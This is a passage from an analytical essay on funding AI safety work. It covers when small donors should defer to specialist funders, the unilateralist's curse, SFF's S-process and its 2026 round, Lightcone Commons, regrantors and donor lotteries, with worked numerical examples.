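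### Ambitious research

Funders can't support projects that people are afraid to propose. Mowshowitz complains that people who must regularly apply for money plan their work around the next application and can't confidently choose ambitious projects. He thinks a version of this is doing huge damage to academic science. EA Funds says that people who can't get money quickly may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good.

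This is plausible but hard to test, because no database lists the projects people abandoned before applying. Some funders also back research they find hard to follow or even disagree with. The LTFF approved $220,000 for the researcher Alexander Turner although Habryka disagreed with much of his research direction. Habryka's reason was that Turner kept getting more insight than expected from an approach that had looked fruitless. The organization ILIAD has an open call for foundational alignment research, including from people outside universities. A fund for research on corrigibility (how to build AI that lets people correct it) gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Ambitious theory can therefore get money, though the sums are small.

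Mowshowitz proposes giving unconditional grants to people who would clearly use them well, partly as a reward for past work. Proven researchers would then not have to worry about how easily outsiders can judge their work. The grants would help beginners much less, because beginners have no past work to reward and few donors know them well enough to trust them.

### Advocacy that funders understand but don't support

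Gates considers grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety, and perhaps the most underfunded part of the field given their urgency and potential. Gates also warns that groups short of money can become so used to scarcity that they fail to act when they could have a large effect. Having founded such a group, Gates knows the field from the inside but also has a reason to see its value. Grassroots groups get less money than research groups, but they are underfunded only if an extra dollar would do more good with them than elsewhere, and donors disagree about whether it would.

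Dickens and the commenter who objected to PauseAI US both knew its work but disagreed about its effects. Their disagreement has little to do with illegibility, since protests and campaigns are public and most people can understand what a protest group is trying to do. A funder who agrees with the commenter isn't neglecting the group or copying anyone. A donor who agrees with Dickens should give to the group because she thinks its critics are wrong, not because she thinks they overlooked it.

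Legal restrictions can also keep funders away from a project. American charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts, known as 501(c)(3) organizations, may do only limited lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns. Groups known as 501(c)(4) organizations can lobby without limit, but gifts to them are not deductible, and private foundations face extra rules when supporting them. The LTFF's legally complex grants included some for work close to policy and advocacy. When a funder holds back for such reasons, its absence is almost no evidence about the project's quality, and an individual donor can often fund the work instead.

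Concern about reputation is harder to interpret. Some funders worry that supporting a group on one side of politics will turn the other side against AI safety. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the forum writer garrison (2026) thinks this fear is mistaken when an issue is as popular as regulating AI companies. He points out that President Trump gave up his tariffs under intense partisan criticism because they were unpopular, and that many conservatives applauded Bernie Sanders when he opposed a surveillance camera company. A few examples can't settle the question, but if the worried funders are right, other donors also have a reason to hesitate, because a campaign that alienates half of the politicians may fail whoever pays for it.

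Some political advocacy groups are also well funded. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That money doesn't help a small protest group, so a donor should check the funding of the particular group she is considering.

Some projects don't receive grants even though evaluators recognize their merit. In 2026 the company that runs SFF's rounds did not carry out some grants that SFF's evaluators had recommended. The company does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, or work with people who advocate violence. SFF also withdrew a grant it had already announced because of the recipient's public statements. A donor who reads only the final list of grants can't tell these applicants from those whose work didn't impress the evaluators.

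## When following a better-informed donor makes sense

A donor who defers to better-informed people can avoid some guesswork about evaluators' reasons. How much she gains depends on what those people actually know and whether other donors are deferring to them too.

### What specialists can find out

Longview (2025) advises most people to give to funds run by professional grantmakers instead of choosing organizations themselves, mainly because the professionals have private information. Before making a grant, they may read dozens of pages, speak to many of an organization's staff and call people who have worked with them. They also track how much cash the organization has, how fast it spends money and who else is likely to fund it. Longview benefits when people take this advice, but it is probably right that a stranger with $5,000 can't get a frank reference about a research director.

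Knowing other funders' plans can matter as much as knowing whether the work is good. Suppose an organization needs $300,000 and a foundation will cover whatever is missing at the end of the year. A donor who gives $5,000 saves the foundation $5,000 and doesn't change the organization's budget. If several donors suspect this, they may all wait for someone else to give, leaving the organization unsure whether it can hire. A fund that talks to the other funders can find out which funding gaps no one else plans to fill.

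regrantorfan, in *A donor’s biggest decision*, makes the case more bluntly. The writer is an anonymous donor whose gifts have ranged from tiny amounts to millions of dollars, and who thinks many donors sound like hobbyists explaining heart surgery to a surgeon. Donors don't feel the consequences of their mistakes and may never notice them, so regrantorfan wants them to leave most decisions to people who do this work full-time.

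The comparison with surgery is weaker for AI safety. A surgeon soon learns whether a patient recovered, but a grantmaker in this field rarely gets such feedback, so years of experience may not have improved her judgement. regrantorfan partly agrees, saying that AI safety has fewer good funds than global health, that these funds disagree more and that their records are harder to assess. A critic who had run an AI policy group looked through the public profiles of staff at five AI safety funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker outside effective altruism. The critic may not be impartial, having struggled to learn what those funders wanted from the group. Still, specialists seem to have a much clearer advantage in assessing things like budgets and references than in judging which strategy will work.

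### Research costs the same whatever the gift

Suppose 20 hours of research lead a donor to an organization that does 10% more good per dollar. If she is giving $5,000, the research is worth as much as another $500 in donations, or $25 an hour. If she is giving $500,000, it is worth $50,000, or $2,500 an hour. If the $5,000 donor could earn $50 an hour after tax and give it away, she would do more good by working 20 extra hours and deferring to somebody else. For her, the research would be worthwhile only if it improved her gift by more than 20%. A donor with $500,000 and the same hourly pay would need an improvement of only 0.2%.

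*Creating a donor-advised fund lottery* (2016) gives a more extreme example, 1,000 hours of research for a $1,000 gift. It adds that research becomes more valuable if the donor publishes it. If her write-up also improves 20 other people's $5,000 gifts by 10%, her time is worth $525 an hour. But she only saves those 20 people work if they don't do their own research, so all 21 gifts depend on one person's judgement.

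The value of a donor's research depends largely on how she would choose without it. Suppose one organization does 10 units of good per dollar and another does 5. If she would otherwise pick at random, she would average 7.5 units, so research that is sure to find the better one would improve her gift by a third. On a $5,000 gift, that is worth about $83 an hour for 20 hours of research. If she could instead defer to a fund that picks the better organization 80% of the time, she would average 9 units without doing any research. Even perfect research would then add only 11%, or about $28 an hour.

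Deciding whom to follow also takes research, but a donor can use the answer more than once. If spending 20 hours comparing funds improves five yearly gifts of $5,000 by 10% each, the research is worth $125 an hour. She would still have to recheck her choice now and then, since both of the established funds open to small donors announced in 2026 that they were closing.

Specialists can have less time per dollar than a small donor does. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments are on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund counted 75 AI safety staff at Coefficient Giving. If all 75 spent 2,000 hours a year only on choosing grants, each hour would have to cover about $6,700, compared with $250 for a donor who spends 20 hours on a $5,000 gift.

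Coefficient has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute came 12 days after the first conversation. An hour of an expert's time may be worth many hours of an amateur's, partly because what she learns from one grant helps her evaluate the next. But someone who has followed a small project for years may know it better than anyone at a large funder.

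### The most optimistic funder decides

Deference can also protect donors from funding something harmful. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which several people want to do good and any one of them can act alone. If each acts on her own judgement, the person who most overestimates a project is the one who goes ahead. This "unilateralist's curse" makes harmful projects happen too often, even though nobody is selfish or biased towards action.

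In one model, a project has a true value V, and each funder's estimate is V plus a normally distributed random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each funder pays for the project if her estimate is above 0. If V is −1, the project does harm, and a single funder mistakenly funds it 16% of the time. With N funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.84^N.

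| Funders who could each pay for the project alone | Chance that the harmful project gets money |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated what the item was worth. Sensible bidders allow for this by bidding less than their own estimate. A funder can likewise ask what she should believe if she is the only one who likes a project. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that when good and bad projects are equally common, four funders do best if each pays only when her estimate is above 1. This cuts the harmful project's chance of being funded from 50% to 9%, while a good project with a value of +1 would still be funded 94% of the time.

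Funders can do even better by voting. If five of them followed the majority, they would support the harmful project 3% of the time instead of 58%. The optimists could still believe in the project and argue for it, as long as they didn't fund it alone. So a donor may have good reason not to fund a project that several other funders considered dangerous, even if she still thinks they are wrong.

*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse affects people who act on their first impression without considering what others' inaction implies. A more thoughtful funder realizes that her decision matters only if nobody else pays, in which case the others probably disliked the project. But if they all held back because they reasoned this way, she could learn nothing about their opinions from their inaction, and she could trust her own impression again.

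The post's solution is for each funder with a favourable impression to go ahead only some of the time. If there are 15 funders whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and funding a harmful project is as bad as missing a good one, each should go ahead on about 15% of her favourable impressions. By the post's formulas, a harmful project then gets money 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows her first impression, but a good project gets nothing 18% of the time. If the funders took a majority vote, they would make either mistake less than 2% of the time. Funders who can talk to each other should do so, because even perfect reasoning alone leads to more mistakes than pooling their impressions.

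Small donors are less exposed to the curse because they can rarely pay for a whole project. If ten donors judge the harmful project independently, and it needs gifts from at least five of them, it will go ahead only about 1% of the time. The danger is greatest when a project is cheap or a donor is rich.

Caution can also stop good projects. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one person can block a project. If donors avoid every project that at least one of five funders dislikes, a good project with a value of +1 will go unfunded 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that much progress came from people who defied the opinion of their time, so it isn't clear that more conformity would have improved history.

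*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession, arguing that loyalty, punishment of dissent and the difficulty of finding better ideas already hold people back, so a general rule against acting alone would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues had suggested that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures. Nobody has measured whether AI safety donors are too cautious or too bold. The curse gives a donor little reason to defer when the worst likely result is wasted money, as with most research projects, but much more reason when a project could help someone build a weapon.

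A majority also protects donors only if its members form their own opinions. A commenter on the post, whose advice is to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru, so that whatever the guru favours looks like a consensus. Similarly, if two of five funders repeat a third one's verdict, those three always form a majority, and the vote is wrong 16% of the time, as often as a single funder.

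### What can go wrong with a single source

Even a very good funder misses things. Coefficient Giving admits in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it was slow to act on the view that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that AISTOF had independently funded some of this work in the meantime. If AISTOF had deferred to Coefficient, it would have been slow too, and Coefficient would have had one fewer example of what it was missing. This is consistent with the theory, in which 25 followers who copied one recommender were exactly as accurate as she was.

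The adviser to wealthy donors who heard organizations ask what Coefficient would think also argued in July 2026 that adding a second funder of Coefficient's size would be better than doubling Coefficient. When one funder dominates, a single member of its staff can practically decide whether an organization survives, and a scandal or loss of money at that funder would hurt the whole field. He recalled that the FTX Foundation's collapse did a lot of damage, although the foundation supplied only a small part of the money in effective altruism. He also thought that no single organization is good at judging both $100,000 grants and $100 million ones.

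He also argued that large grantmakers can't grow fast enough to use all the new money from AI companies, and doubted that any of them could more than double its giving in a year. He meant their total giving, but Coefficient's AI safety commitments are set to grow about sixfold in two years, from $168 million in 2024. So this seems a weaker reason for a second funder than the others.

Suppose there are 100 projects, half of them good, and a funder supports 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. On its own, it funds 40 good projects and 15 bad ones. If a second funder is equally accurate and judges independently, the two together fund 48 good projects and about 25 bad ones. The second funder is worth having if the benefit from a good project is more than about 1.3 times the loss from a bad one. That is likely if bad projects only waste money, but much less certain if some do serious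 harm.

The adviser raised this last problem himself. He also expected new funders to poach experienced staff, make worse grants at first and sometimes pay for the same thing twice. If they hired people with the same views as existing grantmakers, they would add little independent judgement. In response to the unilateralist's curse, he said he wanted only a handful of large funders, probably fewer than 15. He argued that a few funders who compare notes are safer than one that nobody can talk out of a mistake. But comparing notes would make their judgements less independent, so it would matter whether they formed their own opinions first. He told readers to discount his argument because of his business interests.

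Separate funders can still depend on the same money. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* warns that the two largest funders in effective altruism are now exposed to the same volatile source of money. Suppose an organization gets half its income from each of two funders, and each funder has a 10% chance of running out of money. If these risks are unrelated, the organization has a 1% chance of losing all its income. If both funders rely on the same fortune, the chance is 10%, as if it had only one funder.

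### Asking a funder for advice or copying its grants

A donor who trusts Coefficient's judgement has a reason to ask it for advice rather than copy the grants in its database. Coefficient wrote in October 2025 that when outside funders ask for advice, it can typically recommend options it believes are "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures’ marginal AI safety funding".

Marginal funding means the last dollars Good Ventures gives, which do the least good, so the statement doesn't imply that outsiders can do two to five times better than its best grants, or even its average ones. Coefficient Giving offered four reasons for the statement: Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities, some organizations need a wider range of donors, other funders may notice what Coefficient overlooks, and the field as a whole has too little money. The fourth is a good argument for giving to AI safety,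 but it doesn't explain why an outsider's dollar would do more than one from Good Ventures.

Some organizations refuse to take more than a certain share of their income from one funder. If the limit is half, an outside donor's dollar allows Good Ventures to add a dollar of its own. This doesn't double the good the donor's gift does, because the Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have gone to another project. Suppose that dollar would have done 1 unit of good elsewhere, and each dollar does 1.5 units at this organization. The donor's dollar adds 1.5 units and moving the Good Ventures dollar adds 0.5, for a total of 2. If money did no more good at this organization than elsewhere, the match would add nothing. For the total to reach 5 units, each dollar would have to do 3 units of good at the organization.

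An earlier list of funding gaps makes the lower end of the range plausible. In December 2024, 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures was not funding or not fully funding. They included political campaigns, which foundations can't support, and think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to appear under American influence, of which there were probably more than 20. It also described technical research groups as underfunded, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire staff for that area.

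But Coefficient published no calculation behind the figures of 2 and 5, so other people can't check them. It also wants to attract donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than twice as much as the year before, according to its annual letter. However, the claim that other people's money could do more good than its main funder's last grants doesn't flatter Coefficient.

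The claim is also more than a year old, and Coefficient's giving has grown enormously since. Outsiders' advantage has grown if Good Ventures now supports weaker projects than before, because its marginal grants then do less good, but it has shrunk if Good Ventures or the newer funders have filled the best gaps. In its September 2026 update, Coefficient Giving said that staff time was its main constraint and that it expected to keep rejecting some good proposals. Some gaps therefore probably remain, but the old range may no longer apply.

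If the claim is even roughly right, copying Coefficient's grants wastes much of what Coefficient knows. Suppose the $5,000 donor gives to one of its grantees, and Coefficient then gives that grantee $5,000 less. Her gift does as much good as the next $5,000 from Good Ventures. With good advice, it could have done as much good as $10,000 to $25,000 from Good Ventures. If Coefficient doesn't reduce its grant, her gift adds to the amount Coefficient thought it should give the grantee, and may do less good.

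Coefficient reserves personal advice for large donors, but small donors can read its staff's holiday giving suggestions. The only AI safety organization on the December 2025 list was METR, marked as not a Coefficient grantee, so donors could not have found it by copying Coefficient's grants. Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that staff picked many of the suggestions because they suited individual donors, and that the list was not a list of its strongest grantees.

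Donors who follow the list are still deferring to the recommender, and the list's introduction warned that its short explanations would convince only readers who put a lot of weight on the recommender's judgement. Following the list can also cause herding, since every reader interested in AI safety sees the same name. METR's chief executive had called hiring the main obstacle to doing more and better research. Coefficient's staff thought more money would help METR make competitive offers, but there is a limit to how many good people METR can hire in a year. By December 2026, a donor would have to ask METR how close it was to that limit.

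### What the answer depends on

Larger gifts justify more research. A donor with $5,000 and no special knowledge should usually defer to a fund or adviser they have reason to trust. If 20 hours of research would make a $50,000 gift 10% more valuable, that time is worth $250 an hour, which is more than most people earn. A donor with $500,000 could pay someone to investigate. regrantorfan suggests that anyone who wants to make a sizeable gift on their own should at least ask a professional for feedback before giving.

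A donor's own knowledge can matter more than the size of her gift. If a fund is right 80% of the time and prefers A, she should choose B only if her own evidence for B is more than 80% reliable and the fund doesn't already have it. A conversation with a former colleague at A might qualify. A public talk that the fund's grantmakers also attended would not, because the fund has presumably taken it into account. Longview itself recommends giving directly when a donor knows, for example, a person who could test a promising idea with $30,000. It also recommends this when her nationality or politics make her money more useful to a group, or when she disagrees strongly with existing funds about priorities. regrantorfan considers some of the gifts they chose without a fund to be among their most effective, but they made those gifts after years of learning about the area and let professionals allocate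 most of their money.

A donor who consults several sources should find out how independent they are. Suppose two funders, each right 80% of the time, both recommend option A. If they judged separately, she can be 94% confident in A. If the second always copies the first, she can be only 80% confident, and if it copies half the time, 86%. Asking the second funder how it reached its view may therefore be more useful than looking for a third.

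Even a recommender whom a donor trusts completely can send her to an organization that no longer needs her money. In the earlier example, the recommender is right 80% of the time and picks A, and the better organization's first dollars do 10 units of good while the weaker one's do 6. A donor with no evidence of her own should switch to B once A's next dollar does about a quarter less good than its first. She can find out how close A is to that point by asking what it would do with another $5,000 and who would fund that work if she didn't.

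## Funding arrangements that combine several judgements

A donor who asks several people for advice has to decide what to do when they disagree. She may lose what only one of them knows if she averages their opinions, or fund a bad project by mistake if she follows whoever is most enthusiastic. SFF uses an algorithm to handle such disagreements, and Lightcone Commons opened a version of it to other funders in July 2026.

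### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". In its late 2023 round, six evaluators advised two funders, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, according to SFF's announcement of the results.

Each evaluator states how much good another dollar would do at each project, given how much money the project already has. She might value a project's first $100,000 at 9 points per dollar, the next $100,000 at 4 and anything beyond that at 0. These numbers reflect both how good she thinks the project is and how much room for more funding she thinks it has.

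Funders then rate the evaluators in a similar way. A funder might want the evaluator he trusts most to direct his first $1 million, and another to direct the rest once the first evaluator's best ideas have been funded.

The algorithm then distributes the money. The evaluators take turns, and at each turn some of an evaluator's money goes to the project where she thinks the next dollar would do the most good. As a project receives more money, she values additional funding for it less, and her money moves on to the next project.

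Suppose a funder trusts three evaluators equally and has $300,000 for two projects, X and Y. Assume for simplicity that either project could use the whole sum without diminishing returns.

| Evaluator | Points per dollar for X | Points per dollar for Y | Where her $100,000 goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 9 | 4 | X |
| Gil | 1 | 4 | Y |
| Hana | 1 | 4 | Y |
| Average | 3.7 | 4 | – |

A committee that went by the average would give all $300,000 to Y. Under the S-process, X gets $100,000, although two of the three evaluators think it is nearly worthless. If the funder trusted Farah as much as Gil and Hana together, X would get $150,000.

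SFF designed its system to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everyone likes, and it warns readers not to take the grants as the group's average opinion. This should help projects that are hard to understand, because only one evaluator has to understand them. If each of six evaluators independently has a 20% chance of recognizing a good but obscure project, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them does.

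Bad projects are also more likely to find a champion. If each evaluator has a 5% chance of mistakenly championing a particular bad project, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the six does. This is the unilateralist's curse again, but milder, because each evaluator controls only part of the money. That limits the waste but offers less protection against a dangerous project that needs only a small grant. Evaluators who object to a grant can have SFF mark it with an asterisk in the published list, but this doesn't stop the grant, and nobody asked for an asterisk in the 2023 round.

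By 2026, SFF was also giving some weight to the average. Manifund reports that $10.4 million of the $63.1 million in that year's main round came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". The name suggests an artificial evaluator built from the average of the real evaluators' views. If the funder in the example added one and trusted it as much as each of the others, each evaluator would direct $75,000, and X would get $75,000 instead of $100,000.

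Funders can also reach different conclusions from the same advice. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute's recommended grants went to four projects, including $769,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Tallinn's included $60,000 for that think tank and $893,000 for the Center for AI Safety, which got nothing from the institute. A pooled fund with a single committee would have produced one list of grants for both. The two funders could adjust their final amounts by hand, so the difference may not come entirely from how much they trusted each evaluator.

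### Where copying can return

Evaluators in the S-process see a simulation of where the money would go, vote on what to discuss, and hear one another's opinions. They can revise their numbers until the end of the last meeting.

Suppose Farah lowers her score for X from 9 to 3 after the discussion. She now prefers Y, so X gets nothing. The final list of grants would be the same whatever her reason for changing the score. Gil may have told her that the project's founder had misused an earlier grant, in which case the discussion prevented a mistake. Or she may have learned nothing about X and lost confidence because she saw that the others disagreed, like the well-informed participants in March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments who followed the crowd.

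As a precaution, evaluators could write down their scores and reasons before seeing anyone else's, since experiments have found that estimates can converge without becoming more accurate. The S-process partly does this, because evaluators enter initial numbers before the discussions. SFF also lets each evaluator publish her initial and final numbers. If many did, researchers could measure how often an evaluator who alone supports a project withdraws that support, and whether she had heard a new fact or only other people's verdicts.

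Matching offers can make it hard to tell whether a project's funding reflects two judgements or one. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round, many applicants chose to receive some or all of their money as a pledge to match outside donations. According to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the algorithm boosted these applicants' evaluations to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. With a one-to-one match, a project offered $100,000 by SFF receives $200,000 in total if donors give the full matching amount.

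SFF hoped the pledge would give organizations a wider range of funders. But some donors would have given anyway, and others give because they take the pledge as a sign that SFF approves. An organization with 200 new donors may therefore have much less independent support than it appears to.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also publishes recommendations beyond what its own funder pays for, so that other donors can fill the gaps, as in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). This is useful to a donor with $5,000, which is too little to take part in a round. But she can't tell from the recommended amount alone whether one evaluator loved a project or several quite liked it. The difference matters if she has evidence of her own, because that evidence can more easily outweigh one person's enthusiasm than agreement among people who judged separately.

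### SFF's difficult 2026 round

SFF's main round of 2026 had twelve evaluators in three tracks. Applications closed on 22 April, and SFF announced the results on 30 September.

Three weeks before the announcement, Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organizes the rounds, acknowledged in a statement quoted by Manifund that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". The company had also declined to make some grants that the evaluators had recommended.

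These refusals weaken the S-process's main advantage. Farah can get money allocated to X over Gil's and Hana's objections, but X won't receive it if the company then refuses to handle the grant. The company may have had good reasons, but a project that only one evaluator supports is also more likely to look strange or risky to whoever checks the list at the end. If evaluators expect refusals, they may stop backing such projects, and their scores will then make them appear to agree more than they do.

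In response to these problems, the company set up a panel of nine outside organizations to advise on disputed grants. It asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive or negative opinion or abstain. The company says that the panel has no power to decide, and that it had wrongly described the panel in earlier messages as able to approve or veto grants.

A panel like this can supply facts that the evaluators lack. Only four of its members have been named, and three of them (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were on SFF's list of recommended grants in 2023. These three know the field well, but they may also hope for more money from the same funders, so their opinions are less independent than an outsider's.

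The round's budget was also unpredictable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track, which had six evaluators and was meant to be the largest. The Main Track ended at $13.5 million, while the Freedom Track, estimated at $2 million to $4 million, recommended $31.2 million. Every eligible application went to all three tracks, so each applicant could find a supporter in any of three groups. Still, just under half of the money depended on one of the two specialized groups.

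### Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons uses the same basic method but lets any sufficiently large donor join. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), Habryka explains that funders can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves or do both, and can also bring their own evaluators. He suggests that funders who don't yet trust any of the evaluators spend about 10 hours getting to know their work, and that those who want to pick projects directly allow about 50 hours.

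When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. If one is giving $10 million, the other is giving $5 million, and both want a project to get $300,000, the larger funder pays $200,000 and the smaller one pays $100,000. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get only $150,000, they split that amount in the same proportion, so the smaller funder pays $50,000 and the larger one pays $100,000. The larger funder then pays the remaining $150,000 alone, for a total of $250,000.

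Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that funders of nonprofits all want to go last, because other people's gifts leave them more money for things that only they care about. The rule addresses this problem by making the first funder to support a project pay no more than the last. But a funder can still gain by hiding her interest. The smaller funder could save $100,000 by leaving the project off her list if she knew that the larger one would pay the full $300,000 anyway. The platform describes the rule as imperfect but "good enough".

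Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. This should make wrong cascades easier to break, because a funder can see whether five favourable evaluations rest on five sets of evidence or on one conversation with the project's founder. People outside the platform may see much less, because Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* lets funders decide whether to publish their grants and evaluators decide whether to publish their rankings.

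The same openness makes copying easier. By default, every evaluator can see the others' rankings while making her own. Before she reads an application, she can also see ratings of one to five stars from Lightcone's staff. A commenter on the launch post asked whether these ratings would direct money towards the projects the staff like. They might, since evaluators short of time will start with the five-star applications, and a two-star project may never get a careful reading from the person who would have championed it. The platform could prevent this by hiding the stars and the other rankings until an evaluator has entered her own, much as Banerjee proposed for the first people in a queue.

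Unlike SFF, Lightcone Commons doesn't require evaluators to attend meetings or look at every application, which gives specialists more freedom to form their own views. However, Habryka expects funders to give less money on the advice of evaluators who don't discuss their views with others. Evaluators earn 2% of the money given on their advice. This rewards them for explaining their views well, but it could also tempt them to recommend what funders already like.

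The evaluators also have many connections with one another. Habryka, who is an evaluator himself, personally selects them, except for any brought in by a funder. Two of the fifteen, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, are leaders of MIRI. Another, Caleb Parikh, runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which put about $2 million into the first round. People with these backgrounds may know more than outsiders about the projects they judge, but they are also likely to have heard the same things from the same people.

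At launch, Habryka expected the first round to attract $15 million to $25 million, but by 1 November the expected total of grants was about $45 million. One recipient, the prediction market site Manifold Markets, announced that funders had jointly decided to give it $275,000. Lightcone Commons has since confirmed that all the round's grants are decided and has published a report on them. The total is good evidence that funders wanted such a platform, but it is not evidence of the grants' quality.

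Having many funders also does not guarantee varied sources of money. The tentative list at launch totalled about $24 million, including $15 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who also fund SFF's main round. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI companies. If Chen is right, a crash in AI shares could shrink both arrangements at once, even if their evaluators are independent.

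### Giving individuals their own budgets

Funders can also keep judgements separate by giving several people money to grant without asking one another. SFF does this with Speculation Grants, the quick grants that also guarantee a project a place in its main round. Each of the roughly 40 grantors has $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

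These grantors can disagree sharply with the main process. In 2023, they gave the research training programme MATS $885,000. SFF's evaluators and Lightspeed, which ran alongside them, together recommended only about $346,000, but MATS kept the larger sum. This arrangement lets a grantor act on value that the evaluators missed, but also on excessive optimism. SFF's list shows the amounts but not who approved them or why, so other donors can copy these grants more easily than they can learn from them.

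Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme in which a funder gives "direct grantors" budgets to spend immediately. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round allocates to that project goes back into her budget. If the round allocates nothing to the project, she doesn't get the $10,000 back, although funders may refund part of it if the project came close to receiving funding.

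This makes grantors careful, but it also rewards them for predicting the evaluators' opinions. Suppose a grantor thinks an excellent but obscure project has only a 20% chance of winning over the evaluators, while a decent, familiar one has a 90% chance. With $10,000 grants, she can expect to get back $2,000 from the obscure project and $9,000 from the familiar one. If she wants to keep making grants, she has a reason to choose the familiar project, even though the funder gave her a budget to act on what others don't know. Habryka wants funders to increase the budgets of grantors whose choices evaluators later rate highly, which would strengthen this incentive. Funders could weaken it by fixing part of each budget in advance.

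Manifund's regrantors also decide independently, and Manifund publishes their names and grants. This lets anyone check a regrantor's record, but it also lets later donors see the regrantor's choices before making their own. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a $500,000 fund on the site that aims to decide within about a week. A single person can act that fast because nobody else has to agree, but this also means that nobody else has to check the decision for mistakes.

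The FTX Future Fund, which ended when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, kept its regrantors' identities secret. In a discussion started by Young (2026), *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Manifund's founder said he respected the fund's wish to avoid distorting relationships in the community, but thought the secrecy might not have worked.

Young, an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, had heard of groups of friends performing for regrantors, and of one regrantor who gave money to people they found attractive. These stories are second-hand, but they illustrate a weakness of having one person decide alone, with no committee members to notice if she favours a friend. Young would like stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, including prediction markets on whether an evaluator will fail to declare an important one.

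### Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, donors pool their gifts, and a random draw picks one donor to decide where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning equals their share of the pool. If 25 donors put in $5,000 each, each has a 4% chance of directing $125,000, and so still directs $5,000 on average. Donors don't have to trust the other entrants' judgement, since those entrants would otherwise have given their own $5,000 as they pleased.

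The benefit of the lottery is that only the winner has to do research, which saves the other 24 donors time. If 20 hours of research makes a gift 10% more valuable, each hour adds $25 of value to a $5,000 gift but $625 to a $125,000 gift. The winner could also help people outside the lottery by publishing her research, but the lottery doesn't require her to.

A lottery concentrates research in one person and doesn't combine the donors' judgements. Suppose 25 donors are choosing between two organizations, and each would be right 70% of the time without research. If they gave separately, about 70% of the money would go to the better organization on average. If research makes the lottery winner right 85% of the time, that average rises to 85%, but there is a 15% chance that the entire pool goes to the weaker organization. A majority vote among the 25 donors would be right about 98% of the time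 without any research, if they formed their opinions independently.

A lottery suits donors who know little and would otherwise guess or follow a recommendation post. It is less attractive if several of them know something valuable, because each of those donors will probably lose the draw. The winner can reduce this loss of knowledge by consulting the other entrants before she decides. If she copies a large funder, the lottery saves time but adds no new judgement.

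### Do these arrangements choose better grants?

Nobody has shown that any of these arrangements chooses better AI safety grants than an ordinary committee or a single good grantmaker. The case for them rests on theory, experiments with other tasks, and their continued use by funders. The large sums given through them are weak evidence that they choose well, because funders can like a process for its convenience or because it recommends what they already wanted to support.

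A researcher could partly test SFF's preference for champions by using its records of evaluators' scores to separate grants that only one evaluator wanted from grants that most wanted. A few years later, people who didn't know which group each project was in could judge how the projects had turned out. If 30% of one group and 20% of the other had clearly succeeded, the researcher would need about 290 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main round of 2026 recommended 115 grants, so this would take at least five rounds of that size.

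Even then, the share of successes might be the wrong measure, because projects backed by a champion could fail more often and still do more good in total if a few were extremely successful. The test would also leave out projects that neither method funded, and it couldn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the skill of the people using it.

Lightcone Commons charges funders 5% on top of each grant, so $100,000 in grants costs a funder $105,000. To be worth the fee, the platform has to make her money do about 5% more good per dollar granted, or save her time worth $5,000.
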